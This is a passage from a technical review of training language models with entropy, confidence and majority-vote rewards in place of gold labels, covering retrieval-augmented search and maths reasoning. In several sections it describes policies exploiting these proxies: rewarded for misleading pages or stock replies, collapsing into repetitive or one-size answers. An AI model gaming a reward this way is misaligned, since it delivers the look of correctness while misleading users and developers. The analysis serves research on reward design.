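| After the cautious page | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.99 bits | 0.49 bits |

The misleading page gets more than twice the reward of the sound page, even though it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Policy-gradient training makes this worse. In a group with one rollout for each page, the misleading page's rollout has an advantage of +1 and the sound page's has −1, so the model becomes less likely to repeat the search that found the sound page.

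### The assumption that fails

Entropy reduction would be a better guide to correctness if the model's beliefs were a calibrated posterior. The model would then update by Bayes' rule and be right 93% of the time when it was 93% confident. It would still encounter misleading pages, but its confidence would already account for that possibility.

Suppose pages of this kind state the right answer 80% of the time and each wrong answer 10% of the time. After a page that states B, Bayes' rule gives B a probability of only 0.77, and entropy falls by 0.52 bits. A page that states A raises A to 0.89 and lowers entropy by 0.87 bits, so the correct page now gets the larger reward. A belief of 0.93 in B would be justified only if the page were 31 times as likely to appear when B is right as when A is right.

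Language models often make no such allowance and tend to adopt whatever their input states. The model that gave the wrong film for "On the Road Again" had the correct passage in its input. In *URAG*, a benchmark of uncertainty in retrieval systems, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness with false confidence scores. They showed a model its own confidence in each option of a multiple-choice question, but swapped the highest score with a lower one. Accuracy fell with most retrieval methods, even though the documents and options stayed the same.

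### How uncertainty should change

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, propose five axioms for how a model's uncertainty should change when it receives a document:

| Axiom | The model's answer | The document | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positively consistent | Stays the same | Supports the answer | Fall |
| Negatively consistent | Stays the same | Contradicts the answer | Rise |
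| Positively changed | Changes | Supports the new answer and contradicts the old one | Fall |
| Negatively changed | Changes | Supports the old answer and contradicts the new one | Rise |
| Neutrally consistent | Stays the same | Is unrelated | Stay about the same |

The axioms assume that documents are true, which rules out the misleading page. The main test of the first four axioms doesn't depend on this assumption, because it compares the model's answers with gold labels, not the document. In that test, "negatively consistent" covers every wrong answer that stays the same, and "negatively changed" covers every right answer that becomes wrong.

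Soudani and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 Chat and Mistral, on about 3,000 questions each from the datasets Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, the last of which asks about many obscure people and things. For each question, they sampled ten answers with a document and ten without, and computed seven measures of uncertainty, including semantic entropy. Their version of this measure averages the negative logarithms of the groups' probabilities, so its values are not comparable with the bits in the worked example.

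With Llama 2 and retrieved documents, semantic entropy on PopQA fell, as it should, in 72% of cases where the answer stayed right and 94% of cases where it became right. But it rose in only 32% of cases where the answer stayed wrong and 29% of cases where it became wrong. Judging by the percentages, these last two samples had only 73 and 131 questions, so the figures are rough. On Natural Questions, where the samples were larger, entropy rose in 34% and 36% of such cases. On TriviaQA, it rose more often when the answer became wrong, in 55% of cases.

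An entropy reward depends on the size of the fall as well as its direction. These are the average reductions in semantic entropy for Llama 2, calculated from the averages that Soudani and colleagues report before and after retrieval:

| Answer before and after | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1.87 | 1.50 | 2.08 |
| Right both times | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
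| Same wrong answer both times | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Right, then wrong | 0.46 | −0.12 | 0.78 |

Corrections are rewarded by far the most, so entropy reduction carries information about correctness. But five of the six average rewards for wrong final answers are also positive. On PopQA, changing a right answer to a wrong one was rewarded more than keeping the right one.

The table leaves out questions where the model replaced one wrong answer with another. Soudani and colleagues acknowledge that none of their axioms covers this case. It appears very common, since the reported percentages imply that the table's four outcomes cover only about 1,080 of the 3,000 PopQA questions. Some of the remaining answers may have changed only in wording, because the test used exact match. Even so, the average reward for the most common kind of failed search is unknown.

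### Certainty from irrelevant documents

Soudani and colleagues also gave the models documents picked at random from the collection. These couldn't be expected to help, but average uncertainty fell in 36 of the 42 combinations of model, dataset and measure. All six exceptions were on TriviaQA.

One of the largest falls was in a measure called Deg, which is 1 minus the average similarity between the sampled answers. With Mistral on PopQA, a random document lowered Deg from 0.48 to 0.05, so the average similarity rose from 52% to 95%. Documents found by BM25 lowered it only to 0.07. An entropy-like reward based on Deg would therefore have been slightly higher for random documents than for those found by BM25.

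The instructions may explain part of this fall, because a length limit leaves less room for answers to vary. The prompt with a document limited the answer to ten tokens and instructed the model to base it on either the document or its own memory, while the prompt without a document only instructed the model to answer the question.

The averages also combine two opposite effects. When Llama 2 kept the same answer on PopQA despite an irrelevant document, six of the seven measures rose. Semantic entropy, for example, rose from 3.90 to 4.32. Over all questions, however, it fell from 4.86 to 4.37, so it must have fallen by an average of more than 0.49 on the questions where the answer changed.

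This is an inference from two sets of averages, but the other results mostly support it. With both models on all three datasets, Deg rose for unchanged answers and fell overall. Semantic entropy was less consistent, and fell even for unchanged answers with Mistral on Natural Questions.

A fall in entropy on changed answers suggests that the models often replaced a hesitant answer with a confident one. The new one might be a name copied from the document or a stock reply. A model that responds "the document does not mention this" in all ten samples has almost no measured uncertainty and is never right. A policy trained on entropy reduction could earn a reward for producing that reply, whatever it searched for.

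### When irrelevant documents lower certainty

Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite effect on some tasks. They took systems that retrieve ten documents for each query and added ten irrelevant documents from the same database. Most of the systems were built on Llama 3.1 8B. With most retrieval methods, accuracy and certainty both fell sharply when the task was to choose the right description of a code change or to check claims made in conversations. Neither changed much on a set of short programming problems, where the model already scored 88% without retrieval.

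The results differ partly because the studies used different baselines. Soudani and colleagues compared an irrelevant document with no document, while Nguyen and colleagues compared a mixture of retrieved and irrelevant documents with the retrieved ones alone. In the mixture, the irrelevant text can distract the model from useful evidence that had made it more certain. If both results carry over to training, a policy may be rewarded for a useless first search, but may lose some of the reward from a good search if a useless one follows it.

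Answer format also matters. Nguyen and colleagues made every task multiple-choice, so the model couldn't converge on a stock reply or any other answer outside the listed options.

They also measured uncertainty using conformal prediction, which gives a set of options for each question instead of a single answer. It uses calibration questions with known answers to decide how probable an option must be to enter the set, so that the sets contain the correct option about 90% of the time. Larger sets mean more uncertainty.

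Suppose a model always gives one of four options a probability of 94% and each of the others 2%. If the top option is right 95% of the time, sets containing only that option are enough. If it is right only 80% of the time, the sets must also include options with a probability of 2%, so every set contains all four. The entropy is 0.42 bits in both cases.

Unlike entropy, set size therefore increases when a model becomes confidently wrong more often, as long as the calibration questions come with the same kind of documents. Some of the certainty lost in URAG may reflect this difference, and an entropy reward might not have detected that loss. But set size can't simply replace entropy as a live reward, because the calibration questions need gold labels.

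In URAG, more accurate retrieval methods generally had smaller sets, with a correlation of −0.76 between average accuracy and average set size. But accuracy can improve without the sets getting smaller. On one dataset of health claims with three possible verdicts, ordinary retrieval raised accuracy from 45% to 54%, while the average set size barely changed, from 2.62 to 2.65.

### Newer and larger models

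Llama 2 dates from 2023, so its habits may not be those of current systems. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, tested somewhat newer models, each with five retrieved passages. They measured AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are their results for semantic entropy:

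| Dataset | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| PopQA | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| RefuNQ (questions about things that don't exist) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Semantic entropy was useful on ordinary questions but little better than guessing on RefuNQ, whose questions are about things that don't exist. A search for something nonexistent can still return passages about similar things, and Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata suspect that the models answer confidently anyway.

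Larger models did not solve the problem in Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata's tests. Most measures based on the model's probabilities did noticeably worse with Gemma 2 27B than with smaller versions. The researchers attribute this to the larger model being more confident and making fewer errors. A model with 27 billion parameters is small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about the largest models.

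These scores measure uncertainty after retrieval and compare it across different questions. An entropy reward compares uncertainty on the same question before and after a search, so it could be more or less accurate than these scores.

### Checking whether the document supports the answer

If irrelevant documents can make a model more certain, one remedy is to check whether the document supports the answer. Soudani and colleagues do this by multiplying the uncertainty measured with the document by

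1.20 − 0.05E − 0.05S₁ − 0.90S₂.

A small fact-checking model called MiniCheck scores from 0 to 1 how well the document supports the old answer (S₁) and the new one (S₂). E measures how closely the two answers agree. If the document supports neither answer and the answers disagree, uncertainty rises by 20%. If it fully supports the new answer but not the old one, uncertainty falls by 70%.

With Llama 2, the correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 67.5% to 75.9% on Natural Questions, from 73.4% to 79.8% on TriviaQA, and from 63.8% to 72.5% on PopQA. With Mistral, the AUROC rose by only 4.0 points on Natural Questions and 1.6 on PopQA, and it fell by 1.2 on TriviaQA. The correction needs no gold answer for a new question, but Soudani and colleagues chose its constants using 300 labelled questions from each dataset.

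The corrected measure still fell in most cases where it should have risen. On PopQA with Llama 2, semantic entropy rose in only 32% of cases where the answer stayed wrong. It rose in 41% of cases where the answer became wrong, up from 29% before the correction. A better ranking of answers therefore doesn't guarantee that a search leading to a wrong answer will lose reward.

The check also fails when the document is false, because a false page fully supports the wrong answer it contains. In the worked example, the correction cuts the entropy after the misleading page from 0.43 to 0.13 bits, which raises that page's reward to 1.36 bits. If MiniCheck scores the cautious page's support for A at 0.6, the cautious page receives 0.91 bits, still less than the misleading page.

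Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata also use support, but combine it with correctness. They have the model answer from one passage at a time, and label each passage with the average of one score for whether the answer was correct and another for how well the passage supported it. A small model learns to predict this label from the question and the passage. The highest prediction among the five passages is the confidence score.

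With Gemma 2 9B, this raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.81 on questions about nonexistent things and from 0.73 to 0.84 on PopQA, but only from 0.70 to 0.72 on Natural Questions. The predictor needs gold answers only during training, and it runs much faster than sampling ten answers.

The training comparison shows the danger of relying on support alone. The full method trains the predictor both to rank passages by their combined label and to predict correctness directly. With Gemma 2 9B, its average AUROC across the development sets was 0.79. When the ranking used only support, the average fell to 0.71, below the 0.77 from predicting correctness without any ranking. The other two models showed the same pattern.

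### Comparing with random documents

Another remedy changes the starting point of the calculation. If any document makes the model more certain, the reward should count only the extra certainty that the retrieved documents provide. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, apply this idea to a reward based on the probability of the gold answer. For each search, they compute

gain = log P(gold answer | retrieved documents) − average log P(gold answer | random documents).

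Both logarithms are averaged over the tokens of the gold answer. The calculation uses three sets of random documents, taken from searches for other questions in the same training batch. Liang and colleagues chose this baseline over an empty context because an empty context also differs from a real one in length and structure, which can change the model's probabilities regardless of what the documents contain.

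They compared several baselines by training a model with 3 billion parameters and measuring its average exact-match score on seven benchmarks:

| Baseline for the gain | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| Random documents and the model's notes on them | 0.430 |
| Random documents only | 0.428 |
| Lowest-ranked results for the same query | 0.414 |
| Empty context | 0.403 |
| No information-gain reward at all | 0.403 |

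The extra reward brought no benefit when the baseline was an empty context. The lowest-ranked results also made a poor baseline, probably because they were still somewhat related to the question.

The same subtraction would work for entropy, though Liang and colleagues did not test it. The averages that Soudani and colleagues report for semantic entropy on PopQA show how much difference it could make:

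| Documents | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.86 | 5.66 |
| Random | 4.37 | 3.73 |
| Found by BM25 | 3.45 | 3.68 |
| Gold document | 3.19 | 3.26 |

The average reward for a BM25 search is 1.41 with Llama 2 and 1.98 with Mistral when the baseline is a prompt with no document. It falls to 0.92 and 0.05 when the baseline prompt contains a random document. Almost all of Mistral's apparent gain therefore came from having any document in the prompt. The random-document baseline also removes the effect of different instructions, because its prompt differs from the retrieved-document prompt only in the document.

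A random baseline should mainly improve the decision whether to search. If a useless search lowers entropy by 1.93, as a random document did with Mistral, a policy rewarded for the full reduction has a strong incentive to search every time. With the random baseline, the same search gets a reward of about zero, and even a small penalty per search would discourage it.

Useful documents can also make a model less certain. In one example from Liang and colleagues, the question is when the Eiffel Tower was completed, and the search finds a correct passage that mentions 1887, 1889 and the World's Fair. The model could already answer correctly, and the extra year reduced its confidence in 1889. The log-probability was −0.42 with the passage and −0.18 with random documents, so a sensible search had a gain of −0.24.

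Liang and colleagues set gains between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero to avoid rewarding or punishing such cases. Without this rule, the average exact-match score fell from 0.430 to 0.416. They also multiply the remaining negative gains by 0.1. Without this scaling, the penalties taught the model to avoid searching, and the score fell to 0.391.

None of this stops an entropy reward from scoring the misleading page above the cautious one. Both searches start from the same question, so a random baseline subtracts the same amount from each, and the misleading page still scores 0.57 bits higher. The IG-Search reward would rank them correctly, but only because it uses the gold answer. Liang and colleagues suggest that the majority answer from a group of rollouts might replace the gold answer when labels are missing. But if most of the rollouts had read the misleading page, the majority answer would be B.

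## Training a model on its own confidence

Training can also reduce entropy without a new document, by rewarding a model for being sure of its answer or for giving the same answer every time. Unlike a search, which brings in outside information even if some of it is false, this training gives the model no information about the answer. Even so, several groups found in 2025 that it improved accuracy, sometimes as much as training with gold labels did. Most of these experiments used maths problems, because the answers are easy to check afterwards, and did not involve search.

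### Rewards for confidence and agreement

Suppose a response has T tokens, and pₜ is the model's probability distribution for token t. These are the main rewards:

| Reward | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(pₜ) | Tokens that are easy to predict |
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ pₜ), where U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability | Distributions far from uniform |
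| Sequence probability | The product of the probabilities of all T tokens | A response that is likely as a whole |
| Majority vote | 1 if the answer is the most common one among the samples, otherwise 0 | Agreement on the final answer |

Majority vote uses only final answers, so a program must be able to extract and compare them. The other three rewards also use the model's confidence in each word of its reasoning.

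Sequence probability strongly favours short responses. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 10-token response has a sequence probability of 35% and a 100-token response has 0.003%. Token entropy and self-certainty avoid this by averaging over tokens, but predictable filler improves the average. Self-certainty also has no upper limit. In a vocabulary of four words, raising the most likely word's probability from 97% to 99.7% lowers entropy by 0.2 bits but raises self-certainty by 2.5 bits, if the other three words stay equally likely.

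*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents EMPO, a method that lowers a model's semantic entropy. It uses the same kind of reward as *Don't Peek at the Answer*, scoring each answer by the share of samples that agree with it. EMPO skips questions with very high entropy, because the most common answer is unreliable, and questions with very low entropy, because more training risks overconfidence.

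### Early gains

Zhang, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in maths, on 20,000 problems without answers. Its average accuracy on five sets of maths problems rose from 30.7% to 48.1%, compared with 46.8% after training on correct answers. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the general model Qwen2.5-7B rose from 32.1% to 50.1%, compared with 54.5% after training on correct answers. But five worked examples in the prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy to 46.8%, so most of this gain did not require training.

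Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) got a similar effect from an even smaller intervention in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to lower its token entropy on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. After 10 training steps, its average accuracy on six benchmarks had risen from 29.2% to 51.1%. The same training raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on four maths benchmarks only from 23.6% to 24.3%.

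These are peak scores. After about step 10, entropy kept falling, but accuracy fell too, and results could vary by a factor of two between runs that differed only in random seed. Gao, Chen and colleagues also chose the problem because the model sometimes got it right and sometimes wrong, which they could know only by checking its answers against the gold answer.

### Random and wrong rewards

An improvement over the untrained model doesn't show that the reward distinguished right answers from wrong ones. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) suggested that even random rewards could improve a model's reasoning. Following that paper, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) included a control in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* that gave each response a reward of 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability.

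They compared it with their own method, RENT, which rewards low token entropy. They also tested the self-certainty reward from a method called Intuitor, and the majority-vote reward from Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL), which trains a model on the questions it has to answer. All the runs started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. GSM8K contains school word problems, MATH500, AMC and AIME contain competition problems, and GPQA contains difficult science questions:

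| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.6% | 76.2% | 42.3% | 11.0% | 31.1% | 50.2% |
| Random | 91.0% | 77.4% | 45.9% | 15.6% | 34.2% | 52.8% |
| Correct format only | 91.3% | 77.4% | 45.8% | 15.6% | 33.8% | 52.8% |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 92.9% | 78.3% | 52.5% | 20.0% | 33.7% | 55.5% |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 93.3% | 82.2% | 52.1% | 17.2% | 34.6% | 55.9% |
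| Token entropy (RENT) | 91.1% | 82.3% | 51.8% | 27.0% | 36.5% | 57.7% |

The random reward accounts for about a third of the gain from token entropy and nearly half of the gain from majority votes. Rewarding confidence therefore helps, but much less than a comparison with the untrained model suggests. The advantage of token entropy over majority votes comes entirely from AIME, which has only 30 problems.

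It is unclear why random rewards help at all. Prabhudesai and colleagues suggest that updates from correct responses add up while those from incorrect responses cancel out. This can't be the whole explanation, because a random reward discourages a correct response as often as it encourages one. Random rewards and rewards for correct format alone led to almost identical scores, so both runs may have benefited from something else they shared, such as how the researchers ran or evaluated them.

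Except on GSM8K, the models trained on the same questions they were tested on, though without the answers. On GSM8K, where the training and test questions were separate, token entropy did no better than the random reward. One model, Mistral 7B, did improve there, from 38.1% to 49.2% with token entropy but only to 39.3% with the format reward.

Rewards that are almost always wrong can also improve a model. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) chose 32 maths problems on which the most common of 64 sampled answers was wrong, and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on them with majority votes as the reward. After 100 steps, the majority answer was still wrong on every problem, but accuracy on AIME and AMC had improved.

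The model may also have seen the test problems during training. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating System Bias in Self-Rewarding RL*, point out that training text collected from the web can include popular benchmarks. They generated 375,000 new arithmetic problems to rule this out. A convincing test of a confidence reward would use new problems, more than one family of models, and controls with random rewards and worked examples.

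If wrong rewards can raise accuracy, training may mostly bring out abilities the model already had. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found evidence for this by counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts was right. The trained models did better than the original when k was small. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original caught up and sometimes overtook them, whether the training had used EMPO or gold answers.

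### How sharpening works

He and colleagues explain both the gains and their limits by sharpening, in which training concentrates probability on answers the model already preferred. They start from the usual objective:

expected reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ reference policy).

The policy that maximises it multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the reward, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. With a majority-vote reward, the factor is e^(1/β) for responses that give the majority answer and 1 for all others. If the majority answer has a share s, its new share s′ therefore satisfies

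s′ / (1 − s′) = e^(1/β) × s / (1 − s).

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), which is about 2.72 when β = 1. Suppose a model gives 1820 as the year the last Hanoverian king died in 40% of its samples, the correct 1837 in 35%, and 1830 in 25%:

| Round | 1820 | 1837 (correct) | 1830 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
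| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

The proxy reward rises from 0.40 to 0.93 while accuracy falls from 35% to 4%. If the majority answer had been 1837, the correct one, the reward would have risen identically and accuracy would have risen from 40% to 93%.

Sharpening also lowers the maximum reward for a search. The entropy of the three answers falls from 1.56 to 0.43 bits, so a search rewarded for reducing entropy can now receive at most 0.43 bits. With a penalty for each search, an assistant trained this way could stop looking things up while still being wrong.

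In a theorem by He and colleagues, the majority answer's share approaches 100%, and the remaining share shrinks by a factor of about e^(−1/β) per round. The most important assumption is that the majority answer never changes, which is plausible with many samples but doubtful with eight. If a model gives one answer 55% of the time and another 45%, the less common answer wins outright in 26% of groups of eight and ties in another 26%, so chance can decide which answer training reinforces first.

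The theorem also assumes that the majority's share rises in every round. That alone doesn't guarantee that the share reaches 100%, because the increases could keep shrinking. The percentages in the table are correct only if training reaches the optimum in each round and each round uses the previous round's model as its reference. Real updates move only part of the way to the optimum. If the reference stayed fixed at the original model, the odds would be multiplied only once, and the share for 1820 would stop at 64%.

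A fixed reference does little to prevent sharpening in practice, because developers usually set β to 0.01 or less. At 0.01, e^(1/β) is about 10⁴³, so even one round at the optimum would give the majority answer practically all the probability. How fast the model sharpens depends mainly on the size and number of the updates.

### Rising reward and falling accuracy

He et al. tested how long the gains last by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems. At first, training with majority-vote rewards worked as well as or better than training with gold-answer rewards on three sets of competition problems. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising, but accuracy fell, and so did the share of rewards that matched those from gold answers.

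In tests of five confidence rewards, training eventually made the model worse under nearly every combination of sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts. Combining the most stable settings only delayed the collapse until about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

The model failed in different ways depending on the reward. Sequence probability led to very short answers, as its formula suggests. Token entropy, and a similar reward based on the average log-probability of the tokens, led to repetitive text, because repeated words are easy to predict. With majority vote and self-certainty, the model deteriorated more slowly and did not collapse in the first pass through the data. Self-certainty was therefore not the least stable reward in this comparison, even though it has no upper limit.

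The results also depended on the starting model. With majority-vote rewards, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. For a 1.5B Qwen model already trained on worked solutions, more than 80% of the rewards still matched the gold answers at the end of training.

Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from training on gold answers. He et al. recommend choosing a model by the number of steps before collapse, which they say takes little compute and needs no gold labels. But they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards match those from gold answers, so measuring it this way does need labels.

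Sharpening alone doesn't explain such a severe collapse. If majority answers never changed, accuracy would settle at the share of questions whose majority answer was right at the start. With fewer than 1% of rewards correct, almost every sample must give the majority answer, and almost every majority answer must be wrong. Many majority answers that started out right must therefore have changed, which violates the theorem's main assumption.

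One way a model could earn a majority-vote reward without being correct is to learn to give the same answer to every question. A policy that always answers "1" earns the full reward and is almost never right. This would be a case of extremal Goodhart, since agreement was a sign of correctness only while the answers came from attempts to solve each problem.

### Training on one problem or a few

To see sharpening on individual questions, He and colleagues trained 25 copies of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, each on one problem from MATH500, with the average log-probability as the reward. After 100 passes, the model's most likely answer had changed from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, the model became more confident, but whether its answer was correct did not change.

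Sharpening a model's answers to some problems can still change its answers to others. The researchers trained a model on six problems for which the highest-reward response was usually wrong, then tested it on two problems left out of that training. Both answers changed from wrong to right. But both problems had already improved when the model trained on them directly, so its confident answers to them were known to be good. The result therefore doesn't show how often sharpening on some problems helps with others.

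With majority votes and 600 steps, training remained stable on 32 or 128 problems, but accuracy fell with 512 or more. The researchers repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, and all three 512-problem runs collapsed, while none of the 32-problem runs did.

He and colleagues suspect that a model can memorise an answer to each of a few problems without changing much else. A model trained for 600 steps on 32 problems had a KL divergence from the original of only 0.057, about half that of a model trained on 512 problems. They also trained a model on the same 40 AMC problems it was tested on, and its accuracy rose and then stayed stable.

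These results support short training on a small, fixed set of questions. They are less encouraging for an assistant that keeps learning from its users, because it would soon see more than 512 questions. A developer could restart from the original model for each small batch, but the assistant would then lose what it had learned from earlier batches. The small sets were also tested for only 600 steps, and the most stable run on the full dataset lasted longer than that.

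### Changing the confidence reward

Majority votes can make a model's reasoning as uniform as its answers. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, counter this with EVOL-RL, which adds a bonus for unusual reasoning. They compare each response's reasoning with that of the other responses and convert the result into a novelty score u between 0 and 1. The reward is

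0.5 + 0.5u for a majority answer, and −1 + 0.5u for a minority answer.

EVOL-RL also adds a bonus for high token entropy and allows larger updates towards rare responses with high rewards. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on unlabelled maths problems and tested it on AIME 2025:

| Training | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 30.0% |
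| Majority vote (TTRL) | 6.8% | 28.6% |
| EVOL-RL | 17.5% | 39.9% |

Entropy and response length fell sharply at the start with both methods. They stayed low with TTRL, but with EVOL-RL they recovered and accuracy rose with them. The novelty bonus was not always the main reason for this improvement. When the model trained on AIME 2024 problems, removing the novelty bonus lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 17.1% to 15.9%, while removing the entropy bonus lowered it to 6.6%. The novelty bonus mattered more when the model trained on MATH500 problems.

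EVOL-RL prevents a loss of variety, but it can still reinforce a wrong answer because it gives every majority answer a reward of at least 0.5 and every minority answer at most −0.5. In the Hanover example, the model would learn several different arguments for 1820.

Tan and colleagues try to correct the errors in the reward itself. In their arithmetic experiments, they added different kinds of errors to gold rewards and found that rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. A confidently wrong majority causes the more harmful error, because it leads to wrong answers being rewarded.

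A softer reward can reduce this damage. If 1820, 1837 and 1830 have shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, majority vote gives 1820 an advantage of +1.22 and the other two −0.82 each. If each answer's reward is instead its share, as in EMPO, the advantages are +0.93, +0.08 and −1.61, so training no longer discourages the right answer, 1837. Tan and colleagues prove that when the majority is wrong, the softer reward is closer to the gold reward as long as the right answer is at least as common as every other minority answer.

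Their method, RLER, trains two models together and pools their answers, so an error peculiar to one model is less likely to win the vote. It mixes the hard and soft rewards, giving the soft one more weight when confidence is high, and selects which responses to learn from. At the end, it merges the models into one. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they measured average accuracy on six sets of maths problems:

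| Reward | Average accuracy | Correct at least once in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Share of agreeing answers | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Gold answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

The soft reward did badly when used alone, even though it resembles the one in EMPO. EMPO's filter for very high and very low entropy may explain part of the difference.

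RLER has the strongest evidence of stability over a large amount of data. Tan and colleagues report steady results as the unlabelled data grew from 8,000 to 1,024,000 samples, whereas the most stable run by He and colleagues collapsed after about 68,000 questions, counting repeats. But the two experiments used different models. Pooling two models' answers also can't remove a mistake that both make.

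Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, replace token probabilities with a measure of how strongly a response would change the model. For each response, their method, VIGOR, computes the gradient of the average negative log-probability, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the model's weights. The score is

−√T × (length of the gradient).

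VIGOR ranks eight responses by this score and gives them evenly spaced rewards from −1 to 1. The factor √T is necessary because longer responses tend to have smaller gradients. Without it, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote longer and longer responses, and its accuracy on GSM8K ended at 0.08% instead of 81.8%.

With the correction, training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on three maths benchmarks from 42.6% to 69.8%, compared with 66.5% for Intuitor and 67.1% for training on gold answers. After 10 steps on the smaller model, 70.5% of the top-ranked responses and 52.7% of the bottom-ranked ones were right. After 20 steps, the figures were 72.3% and 63.4%, so the gap had narrowed from 17.8 to 8.9 percentage points.

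Wen and colleagues suggest that a gradient over many weights is harder to exploit than token probabilities. But the gradient shrinks to zero as the model becomes certain of every token, so a policy can still raise its score by becoming more confident. Their main runs lasted only 66 steps for the larger model and 156 for the smaller one. In their longest comparison, VIGOR's accuracy stayed stable over 198 steps while Intuitor's declined. This shows that VIGOR can delay a collapse, but the runs were too short to show whether accuracy would hold for 1,000 steps.

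### Checking the answer from outside

He and colleagues consider outside checks more promising than any confidence reward, because a program that checks arithmetic or runs code doesn't become less reliable as the model changes. They also tested a weaker check, in which the model judges its own solutions to a number puzzle. The puzzle is to combine given numbers to reach a target, so checking a solution is much easier than finding one.

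Around step 200, the model's judgements became less accurate as the policy exploited their mistakes, but their accuracy later recovered and true performance kept rising. The result depended on the model's ability to follow instructions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved with only one of the two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions improved with both.

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines majority voting with Lean, a programming language for writing and checking mathematical proofs. The model answers each problem eight times. A separate system then translates the problem and the most common answer into Lean and tries to prove the answer is right. If it succeeds, responses with that answer receive a reward of 1 and all others receive 0.

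If the proof fails, the answer may still be right, so JURY-RL uses a fallback. Let α be the majority's share. For each minority response, let z be the proportion of the other minority responses that agree with it, and z̄ the average of z. The rewards are

α(z − z̄) + 0.01α² for a minority answer, and −0.01α + 0.01α² for the majority answer.

Suppose four responses give 12, three give 15 and one gives 18, and the system can't prove that 12 is right. After the usual scaling, the advantages are −0.02 for 12, +0.84 for 15 and −2.42 for 18. The fallback barely penalises the most common answer and mainly rewards the second most common, which is unchecked.

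Chen and colleagues trained three models and averaged their scores on nine benchmarks in maths, coding and other subjects:

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.0% | 28.0% | 29.5% |
| Self-certainty | 29.8% | 28.4% | 41.0% |
| Token entropy | 33.5% | 27.7% | 41.2% |
| Majority vote | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| Proof check, with majority vote if the proof fails | 28.3% | 30.6% | 34.2% |
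| Proof check, with no reward if the proof fails | 33.5% | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| JURY-RL | 35.4% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
| Gold answers | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |

JURY-RL performs nearly as well as training on gold answers with all three models. On a validation set of 5,000 maths problems, models trained with JURY-RL improved steadily throughout training, while those trained with token entropy or self-certainty as the reward improved early and then collapsed.

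One comparison suggests caution about the smaller differences. When a failed proof triggers a fallback to majority vote, the majority answer earns 1 whether or not the proof succeeds, so by the paper's formula the reward is identical to plain majority vote. Yet the two methods' scores differ by 4.4 and 7.3 points for the two Qwen models. Chen and colleagues attribute this to reinforcing unproven answers, but plain majority vote reinforces them too. The gap must come from chance or some other difference between the runs, and it is larger than JURY-RL's lead of 0.9 to 2.8 points over majority vote.

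The check is also less reliable than Lean itself, because the translation can change the meaning of the problem. About 84.5% of the answers the check accepted were right, compared with 75.9% for a language model acting as judge. The check accepted 88.0% of right answers, while the judge accepted 96.1%.

A system can use this kind of check only when it can state the question formally. Lean can verify a proof about numbers, but it can't prove that William IV died in 1837 unless someone supplies that fact as an assumption. For most questions that need a search, the outside evidence has to come from documents, which may be wrong.

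## Combining proxies with each other and with known answers

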